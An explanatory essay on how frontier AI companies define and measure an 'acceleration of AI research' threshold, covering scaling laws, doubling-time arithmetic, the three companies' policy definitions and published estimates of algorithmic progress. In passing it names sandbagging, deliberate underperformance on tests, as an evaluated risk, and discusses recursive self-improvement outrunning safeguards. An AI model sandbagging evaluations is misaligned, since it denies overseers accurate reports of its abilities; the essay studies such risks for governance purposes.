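# Measuring the acceleration of AI research as a threshold for security policy

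## What it means for AI research to speed up

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a level of ability or effect at which a company or a law calls for stronger safeguards. Most thresholds describe harm that a model could help someone cause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold in the policy concerns AI research itself. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Other companies have made similar promises. To apply them, someone has to measure how fast AI is improving and compare that rate with an earlier one.

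The rate of AI research matters to security policy because faster research leaves less time to build safeguards. Anthropic has said it worries that acceleration in AI research alone could bring on all the other threats in its policy very quickly. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, wrote in November 2026 that the rate "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase" (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

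### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. In OpenAI's November 2026 post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how such a model is made. The developer builds a large computer, uses it to pretrain a model on a very large amount of data, and then applies further techniques to draw out what the model can do.

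In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later training may use fine-tuning, which is more training on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, get much of their ability from this later training.

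Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They hold everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, which is why so much of the security debate concerns weight theft.

How good a model is depends on its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), the methods, and the data. Researchers estimate pretraining compute with a rule of thumb of about six operations per parameter per token. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

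### Loss, scaling laws and effective compute

Pretraining loss is a base model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A base model is a model as it leaves pretraining. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and these losses are averaged over the whole text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

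A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, start from a widely used version:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. Because of the exponents, reducing the other two terms takes large increases in N and D. If α were 0.3, halving the second term would take about ten times as many parameters.

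Nobody knows exactly how low the loss can go. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach that floor, while each small reduction in loss comes with a larger gain in ability. A flattening loss curve is therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving.

Developers can also lower the loss without more compute. Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. A method is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same performance with half the compute. Ho and colleagues include this in the scaling law by letting N and D count for more each year, as though better methods had enlarged the model and the dataset. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date.

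The model above took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Suppose that a year later the company's researchers can reach the same loss with 0.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so their methods are three times as efficient. The company also triples the compute it uses for training, to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The new model's effective compute is 3 × 3.6 × 10²⁴, or 10.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is nine times the old figure. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with last year's methods on nine times as much compute.

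This accounting works best for pretraining. Ho and colleagues leave out later gains from fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, which can be large. Reasoning in writing does not lower a model's perplexity, as Pachocki concedes, though it makes the model much more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

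### Doubling times and acceleration factors

Quantities such as effective compute grow by multiplication, which is hard to see on a chart with a linear scale. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of METR's estimates for programming tasks: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a linear chart marked in hours, the increase from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is barely visible and the increase from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 looks far larger, even though the first was eightfold and the second fourfold. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal multiplication, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line and an acceleration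 as an upward bend.

The slope of such a line is easiest to state as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) per year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better pretraining methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every 8 months, which is equivalent to doubling effective compute over the same period. That is 1.5 doublings a year, or a yearly factor of about 2.8. If progress were twice as fast, the doubling time would be 4 months and the yearly factor would be 8.

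Doubling the rate of progress means squaring the yearly growth factor. In an example from a footnote to Anthropic's threshold, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9×. At double the rate, it would grow about 81× in a year, not 18×. METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubled every 7 months, or grew about 3.3× a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer pace at about 10× a year, so the yearly factor has roughly tripled but the rate has only about doubled.

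When quantities multiply, their growth rates in this sense add. If better methods doubled effective parameters every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute, which is proportional to the product of the two, would double 1.5 times a year, or once every 8 months.

Every claim of acceleration needs a baseline, which is the rate of progress in an earlier period. The acceleration factor is the current rate divided by the baseline rate. For example, going from a doubling every 8 months to one every 4 months is an acceleration factor of 2. If the baseline were a doubling every 6 months, the same current rate would give a factor of only 1.5, so a company that is free to choose its baseline can partly control whether it has crossed its own threshold. METR's study of Anthropic used March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is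 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Noise matters as much as the baseline, especially over short periods. METR's time horizon estimates rose from 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is two doublings in six months, or one every 3 months. But Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. Even if the GPT-5 figure were exact, the doubling time could be anywhere from about six weeks to about eight months, and eight months would mean no acceleration.

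Analysts can compare some measures without taking logarithms. For example, a capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single score, and analysts directly compare the points gained per year. The result still depends on a choice of scale, as it does with logarithms, because the makers of the index decide through their statistical model which gains count as equal. A different choice could make the measured acceleration larger or smaller.

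### Four quantities that can move apart

People who talk about AI speeding up research may have any of four quantities in mind.

The first is a researcher's productivity, usually given as a productivity multiplier, which is how many times more work a researcher does with AI help than without it. The output of a research team is what its members finish together, such as completed experiments, and it depends on shared resources as well as individual speed. The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast methods and data improve. The rate of aggregate capability progress is how fast models improve from all causes, including compute.

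A hypothetical laboratory shows how much these can differ. It has 100 researchers, each of whom prepares one experiment a week, and its computers run all 100. The efficiency of its methods and its training compute each triple every year, so effective compute, used here as a proxy for aggregate capability, grows 9× a year. Then the researchers get an AI assistant and each prepares two experiments a week, but the computers can run only 110 a week in total. Suppose that algorithmic progress speeds up in exact proportion to the number of finished experiments, which is a generous assumption.

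| Quantity | Before | With the assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of a researcher | 1 experiment prepared a week | 2 | 2× |
| Output of the team | 100 experiments finished a week | 110 | 1.1× |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | 3× a year | about 3.3× a year | 1.1× |
| Rate of aggregate capability progress | 9× a year | about 10× a year | 1.05× |

Productivity has doubled, but the models are improving only 5% faster. Most of the gap is due to the shortage of computers. The rest is due to the half of this laboratory's progress that came from buying more compute, which the assistant did not speed up. For the same reason, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress would not double the rate of overall progress. Methods would improve 9× a year and compute would still grow 3×, for a total of 27× and an acceleration factor of 1.5. Doubling the overall rate would mean reaching 81×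 a year, and if compute growth didn't change, algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its old rate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April revision that it meant the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities. The example of the invented laboratory suggests that doubling this rate is much harder than doubling productivity.

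The figures from real companies are also far apart. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate over roughly the past year. Both figures can be right because they measure different things. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, concludes that the productivity multiplier from coding agents was above 2 if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

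Even one person's speedup depends on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) distinguishes the tasks people did in a typical day before AI from the tasks they do now with it. For example, a researcher who used to draw two charts a week may now ask an AI for fifty. The speedup is enormous compared with drawing all fifty by hand, which nobody would have spent the time to do, but modest for the tasks in the old working week. METR expects the gain in the value of the work to lie between these two speedups, and a self-reported 12× could easily refer to the new tasks.

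Aggregate progress can also speed up without help from AI. The invented laboratory would reach an acceleration factor of 2 if it increased its training compute 27× in a year and its researchers worked exactly as before. Attribution means working out how much of an acceleration AI caused and how much came from compute, staff or other factors. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and traced it to reasoning models. Those models are a change in method, and the finding doesn't show how much AI tools contributed to the research behind them. Extra compute is another likely cause of acceleration. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos performed ahead of trend on coding tasks, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the company might have made an unusually large jump in training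 compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which is consistent with a much larger model. A jump of that size brings forward progress that would otherwise have come in later years.

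## How AI companies define the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that treats a large enough acceleration of AI research as a capability threshold. Each policy also covers models that can do the work of research staff, whether or not progress has sped up yet. The companies use different baselines and multiples, and they differ on how long the faster rate must last and what must have caused it. The same year of progress could therefore meet one company's threshold but fall well short of another's.

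### Anthropic's definition from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic first added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The company worried that progress might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. It also thought such models might give early warning that AI would soon automate research in other fields.

Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, split the threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The upper level, AI R&D-5, required the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", where effective scaling means growth in effective compute. Anthropic would consider this level reached if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or was expected to grow, as much in one year as in two average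 years between early 2018 and early 2024.

Anthropic estimated the average growth in effective compute at 35× a year by multiplying 4.2× for training compute, 2.8× for better algorithms and 3× for improvements made after pretraining. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, multiplying effective compute by 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The first two factors came from published estimates, but the third was Anthropic's informal guess, and it accounts for nearly a third of the baseline rate on a logarithmic scale. Without it, the baseline would be about 12× a year, and doubling it would give about 138× a year instead of 1,225×.

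Anthropic could also rule out both levels without measuring the rate if a model could not carry out a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This stopped working as models improved. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, and Anthropic wrote that ruling out the entry-level threshold had become difficult and more subjective than it would like.

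Another weakness of the 2025 definition was that its heading referred to an ability to cause acceleration, but its numerical test did not specify a cause. A rival company could have met the test without any help from AI by paying for an enormous training run.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, expressed the threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified this phrase to rule out a reading based on researchers' productivity. On its website, Anthropic described the April update as minor and said it did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, it wrote that the new wording of this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

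Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is substitution: the company's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, for which Anthropic sets these conditions:

- The company observes or expects aggregate capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate.
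- The rate is double each of two baselines. One is the pace the company thinks it would manage if AI gave its researchers little help. The other is the fastest pace it has kept up with little such help over an extended period, meaning at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity.
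- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The two baselines give different thresholds when something other than AI changes the pace of progress. Suppose the fastest extended progress without AI's help was 9× a year, with compute and efficiency each growing 3×. If investors then pay for compute to grow 9× a year, Anthropic would expect effective compute to grow 27× a year even without AI's help, so double the rate would be 27², or 729×. If compute growth instead falls to 1.5×, the expected rate without AI is only 4.5×. AI tools might double that rate, to about 20× a year, but the threshold would stay at 9², or 81×, because of the company's past record.

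In the July changelog, Anthropic addressed a more extreme version of this problem, saying it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. It reasons that the trend may well continue without accelerating as long as other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to mark "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", a loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. This aim is defensible, but it means AI could be doing most of the company's research before the threshold is met.

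The last two conditions have different standards of proof. AI's role in the doubling need only be plausible, so Anthropic cannot dismiss an acceleration just because its cause is uncertain. Further acceleration has to be likely. Suppose AI takes over all the coding at a company, and the rate of progress doubles but then stays there because no coding is left to automate. The threshold would not be met, even though automation had a large effect.

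The newer wording is harder for an outsider to check than the 2025 version. It gives no years for the baseline, mentions effective compute only in an example, and does not specify whose models count. It also has no lower level like AI R&D-4. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

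### The arithmetic of doubling and of a fivefold rate

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate, effective compute grows 81× a year instead of 9×. The company can reach this by doubling the rates of both compute and efficiency, so that each grows 9× a year instead of 3×. But if compute still grows only 3×, efficiency has to grow 81 ÷ 3 = 27×. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three years of efficiency gains in one year.

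The same method works for any multiple. Let c be the growth of compute and e the growth of efficiency, both in doublings per year. For overall progress to become m times as fast while compute growth stays the same, efficiency must improve m + (m − 1)c/e times as fast. In Anthropic's example c and e are equal, so the result is 2m − 1. Efficiency must then improve three times as fast to double the rate of overall progress, and nine times as fast to reach the fivefold rate in OpenAI's policy.

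| Rate of overall progress | Growth of effective compute in a year | Growth of efficiency in a year, if compute grows 3× | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9× | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Double | 81× | 27× | 2.5 months |
| Fivefold | 59,049× | 19,683× | about 26 days |

How much faster efficiency must improve depends on how much of the baseline came from compute. In version 2.1's figures, compute grew 4.2× a year and everything else together grew 8.4×. Doubling the overall rate with compute growth unchanged would require everything else to improve about 2.7 times as fast, slightly less than in the simpler example.

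A company would be unlikely to keep up a fivefold rate for a full year, since it would soon run into limits such as the time it takes to train a model. On these figures, six months at that rate would still multiply effective compute by 243.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline. This level measures help given to researchers, so a model could reach it with little change in the rate of progress if, as in the invented laboratory, a shortage of computers offset most of the gain.

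OpenAI's Critical level is for a model that can recursively improve itself, which the company equates with fully automated AI research and development. Either of two indicators is enough to place a model at this level. The leading indicator, which would appear before progress speeds up, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator, which would appear only after progress has sped up, is a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace would have to be sustainable for several months. OpenAI gives the example of a generation in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks for a generation in 2024. Six months at the faster pace would produce six or seven generations.

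OpenAI has since published other safety documents without replacing these levels. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. That framework's tiers for the risk of losing control of a model describe what the model can do and contain no speed-up multiple. When the new framework was released, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to evolve the Preparedness Framework and said it needed a broader approach that extended beyond it. The self-improvement levels were still in use in November, when the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for OpenAI's newest models, included evaluations for the High level.

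### Criticism of OpenAI's Critical level

The May 2026 forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late, that no one can measure it, and that OpenAI alone decides whether a model has reached it. OpenAI has a better answer to some of these objections than to others.

The critic argues that the leading indicator comes too late, because a model that does research better than the best humans leaves no time to prepare. Even more happens before the lagging indicator is met. Six months at five times the 2024 rate equals two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate, which the critic rounds to about three.

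That calculation assumes the rate jumps straight to 5×. Suppose instead that it climbs steadily from 1× to 5× over a year and then stays there. It reaches 2×, the multiple in Anthropic's policy, after three months. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in four and a half months at the old rate. If "several months" means six, the company meets OpenAI's lagging indicator only after 18 months, when it has made five and a half years of progress at the old rate.

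OpenAI could reply that its High level gives a warning before Critical. It describes High as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. Its other thresholds can also slow it down before self-improvement reaches the Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident and early evidence that a coming model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company is therefore unlikely to carry on unchanged until progress has been five times as fast for months. Yet the High level does not require a halt, and the criticism is right that the self-improvement thresholds have no further trigger at two, three or four times the old rate.

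The complaint about measurement is harder to answer because OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or specify how many months are "several". The threshold therefore falls short of OpenAI's own standard for tracked categories, which requires that evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the potential harm.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* goes too far, however, in claiming that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within measurement error. It cites Epoch's estimate of how quickly pretraining efficiency doubles, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Even if the true doubling time were 14.3 months, a fivefold acceleration would shorten it to 2.9 months, well outside the interval. A twofold acceleration would shorten it to about 7 months, well inside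 the interval, so uncertainty of this size is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's. An estimate based on only a few recent months would have errors of its own, though, and the paper is right that researchers measure gains from post-training even less precisely.

OpenAI has accepted a late warning by choosing a large multiple, but a large multiple also makes it easier to attribute the acceleration to AI. In the worked example, a company could double its rate of progress without AI's help by increasing its compute 27× in a year. A fivefold rate would require a 19,683× increase. No company could build that much compute in a year, so a sustained fivefold rate would be strong evidence of automated research.

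OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a capability threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If it did the same for self-improvement, it would treat the threshold as crossed sooner, because the vague wording makes a crossing hard to rule out, but the decision would still be OpenAI's.

To support the complaint about self-certification, the critic compared the categories in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Outside organizations had helped evaluate biological risk, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but none had evaluated self-improvement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has since accepted part of the argument. He said that voluntary frameworks may eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly with third-party auditors (Kumari, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development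 shows signs of self-improvement*, September 2026).

Anthropic, like OpenAI, determines for itself whether it has met its own threshold. If it concludes that a model crosses the threshold, and the public version of its Risk Report omits important information, it must obtain an outside review of the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, can request a review at other times. Reviewers may disagree publicly, but the automatic review begins only after Anthropic concludes that the threshold has been crossed, so a company that wrongly concluded otherwise would face less scrutiny.

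The critic also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic allowed itself a similar exception in version 2.1, so this is a weakness of voluntary policies in general more than of OpenAI's definition.

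As a replacement, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that OpenAI halt development when METR's time horizon, evaluated by an independent body, passes two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs about that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts. The proposal's advantages are that it sets a definite number and needs no baseline. Assuming the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, the critic hoped for roughly two years to prepare. At that rate, starting from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 and counting two months as about 330 working hours, reaching the threshold would take nearly five doublings, or about 17 months from February 2026.

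This threshold would also be hard to measure. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, and tasks that take two months are slow and expensive to test on people. A time horizon also measures ability, so a company could pass the threshold without its research accelerating. The time horizon would work better as a leading indicator alongside a measured rate of progress than as a replacement for it.

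### Google DeepMind's two levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, includes a threshold called ML (machine learning) R&D acceleration level 1. A model reaches this level once someone has used it to accelerate AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework does not give a multiple, define "substantially" or specify which historical rates apply, so one assessor might count a 30% acceleration while another might wait for a doubling.

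The wording is in the past tense, so acceleration that Google DeepMind only expects would not count. However, the company sets "alert thresholds" that should warn it when a model might reach one of these levels before the next full assessment, and it may test more often if progress is fast.

Google DeepMind's other research threshold, automation level 1, applies regardless of the rate of progress. A model reaches it if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" most naturally means whichever team one chooses, so automating a single small group would not be enough.

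Google DeepMind has an unusual rule for both levels: in addition to formal tests, it may use information about how much its models have sped up its own work. It can do this because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. When it tests for dangerous uses such as cyberattacks, by contrast, it has to allow for outsiders who work harder than its own testers to bring out a model's abilities. Information about the company's own speedup is direct evidence of the effect that matters, but outsiders cannot see most of it.

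Google DeepMind also expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into the company's workflows, not from a model alone. Its threshold, however, applies to a single model. If several models and new software tools speed up research together, the framework does not specify which model has reached the level.

### How the definitions differ

The acceleration tests of the three companies compare as follows.

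| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, lagging indicator for Critical | Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended past rate without significant AI help | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Historical rates", with no dates |
| Multiple | 2× | 5× | "Substantially" faster |
| Duration of the faster rate | No minimum | Several months | No minimum |
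| Attribution | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The model causes the improvement | Use of the model results in the acceleration |
| Forecasts | An expected doubling counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's baseline leaves out periods of significant AI help and OpenAI's is fixed at the year 2024, so neither rises as AI speeds up research. Google DeepMind's "historical rates" could come to include years in which AI had already done so. Each acceleration would then raise the rate that the next one had to beat, and a steady increase might never count as substantial.

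Only OpenAI sets a minimum duration for the faster progress. This makes a false alarm less likely, because rates measured over a few months are noisy. Anthropic requires its record of past progress to cover at least three model generations but sets no minimum for the faster period, so a few unusually good months could look like a doubling of the rate.

The wording on attribution matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it usually will be in a company that is adding staff, compute and AI tools at the same time. Under Anthropic's "plausible" standard, the company would treat the threshold as met when in doubt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both refer to cause and effect without saying how sure they must be of the cause, so either could decide that an unproven cause did not count.

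Anthropic is also the only one of the three whose acceleration test explicitly includes forecasts. A company that expects progress to double next year can prepare before it happens, which is the main advantage of a leading indicator. But outsiders cannot check the forecast at the time, and a company under commercial pressure could put off forecasting a doubling until it had clearly happened.

The thresholds for replacing research staff also differ. Suppose a company's models could do the work of all its researchers, but no better than they do and at four times the cost. The models would meet Anthropic's threshold immediately, even if the pace of progress had not yet changed. They would not meet Google DeepMind's automation level, because the costs would not be comparable. OpenAI's framework describes the Critical level as fully automated research but defines its leading indicator as a superhuman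 agent, so whether the models met it would depend on which phrase the company followed.

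## Past rates of progress estimated from published training results

The baseline for an acceleration threshold comes from years when nobody measured the rate of progress consistently, so researchers reconstruct it from published records of trained models. For each model, they need the training compute, the release date and a score on a common test. They estimate how much of the improvement in scores came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods and data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure technological progress, as the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. Such a remainder also includes the effects of anything the researchers failed to measure.

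### Image classifiers

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate in *Measuring the algorithmic efficiency of neural networks* (2020). They measured how little compute later designs needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 program for classifying photographs. They re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found a 44-fold reduction, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). That is about five and a half halvings, or one every 16 months.

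The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the level of performance chosen. If the target is easy, early models could have reached it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have saved little. If only the newest models can reach it, the old methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute, so the saving looks enormous. On ImageNet, the standard test for image-recognition programs, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, compared with every 6.7 months for 80% and about every 20 days for 88%.

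"Algorithmic progress in computer vision" fitted one equation to over a hundred image classifiers, predicting accuracy from training compute, dataset size and year, so it didn't need to choose a target accuracy. In the central fit, a year of progress improved accuracy as much as multiplying training compute by about 2.8. Bootstrapping, which repeats the fit on many random resamples of the data, gave a mean doubling time for compute efficiency of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Efficiency could therefore have been growing by anything from 1.4× to 10× a year.

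Erdil and Besiroglu's equation assumes a constant rate of progress because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately. They warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant.

### Language models

In 2024, Ho and colleagues extended this approach to language models. Their estimate matches the figure for better algorithms in Anthropic's 2025 baseline.

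The team began with over 400 models whose perplexity was available for at least one of three standard text collections. Most of the results came from about 200 papers, and the team evaluated 25 models itself. Only 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the information the method requires: perplexity, date, number of parameters and training dataset size. The team then kept at most three models from each paper so that a few papers would not dominate the results.

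The next step was to add time to the scaling law:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the size of the dataset. Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants, a and b, describe how quickly better methods reduce the two sources of error. The main version leaves out the irreducible loss because the data were too poor to estimate it. Including it gave a similar doubling time of 8.8 months.

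The doubling time follows from the fitted constants. In one year, better methods divide the first error by e^a. Without them, a developer would have to multiply N by e^(a/α) to get the same reduction. Effective parameters therefore double every (α/a) × ln 2 years, and effective data every (β/b) × ln 2 years. With the central estimates of a = 0.004 and α = 0.068, effective parameters double about every 12 years. Effective data doubles about every 9 months, based on central estimates of b = 0.036 and β = 0.040. Effective compute grows at the sum of these two rates, so it doubles every 8.7 months. The median across the bootstrapped fits was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

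These figures are only weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from using data better, because neither a nor b was statistically distinguishable from zero. When one was higher in a resample, the other tended to be lower, so only their combined effect was reasonably stable.

Ho and colleagues also had to choose among many possible equations. Each benchmark might need its own constants, for example, or the exponents might change over time. They compared about 90 equations by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each equation to the data with one model removed, predicting that model's result, and repeating this for every model. They preferred an equation with separate constants for each benchmark but a single rate of progress. Another predicted very slightly better, but it had two more parameters and gave a different rate for each benchmark.

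Pooling the ten best specifications gave a median doubling time of 7.8 months and a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Cross-validation doesn't narrow the interval much because it scores equations on how accurately they predict loss, and equations with quite different rates of progress can score almost equally well. The estimate also depends on how training data is defined. When the team counted every token a model processed, including repeats, the median was 3.5 months if they excluded models with an unknown number of repeats and 9.1 months if they assumed those models were trained on their data only once.

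Over the same period, training compute doubled about every 6 months, faster than efficiency did, which affects how hard the companies' thresholds are to reach. Starting from these rates, and with compute growth unchanged, efficiency would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress, compared with 3 times in Anthropic's example.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

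Newer studies mostly find faster progress, though they don't all measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaced perplexity with a capability score built from 38 benchmarks. It used three families of Meta's LLaMA models to separate the effect of compute from that of time. The models in each family share the same methods and data but differ in compute, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves the score. After allowing for this, the paper estimated that the compute needed for a given score fell about 6× a year. The estimate was 4× a year based on the LLaMA 2 family and 20× based on LLaMA 3.1, and the full range ran from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

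*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a larger dataset, of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, to separate progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular developers. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over 3× a year. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, and within one company the most efficient models were about 41 times as efficient as the least. An industry average may therefore be a poor baseline for any one company. Differences in efficiency mattered less among the best models, where compute explained 80–90% of performance.

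The highest estimate is for catch-up, the rate at which the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) fitted a line for each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, using the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The slopes ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a weighted average of about 60×. Scher replied to a critic that dropping two influential models reduced the 60× to 44×, but conceded that no particular number from the method deserved much confidence.

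Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can copy the leaders. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model then seems very efficient because the compute used for the larger one usually isn't counted. Catch-up is a good guide to how fast capabilities spread but a poor baseline for a threshold about the best models. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes a single range of 3× to 60× a year that covers both catch-up and frontier progress.

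In February 2026, Anson Ho, who led two of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess for the rate of progress, including improvements after pretraining, was about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

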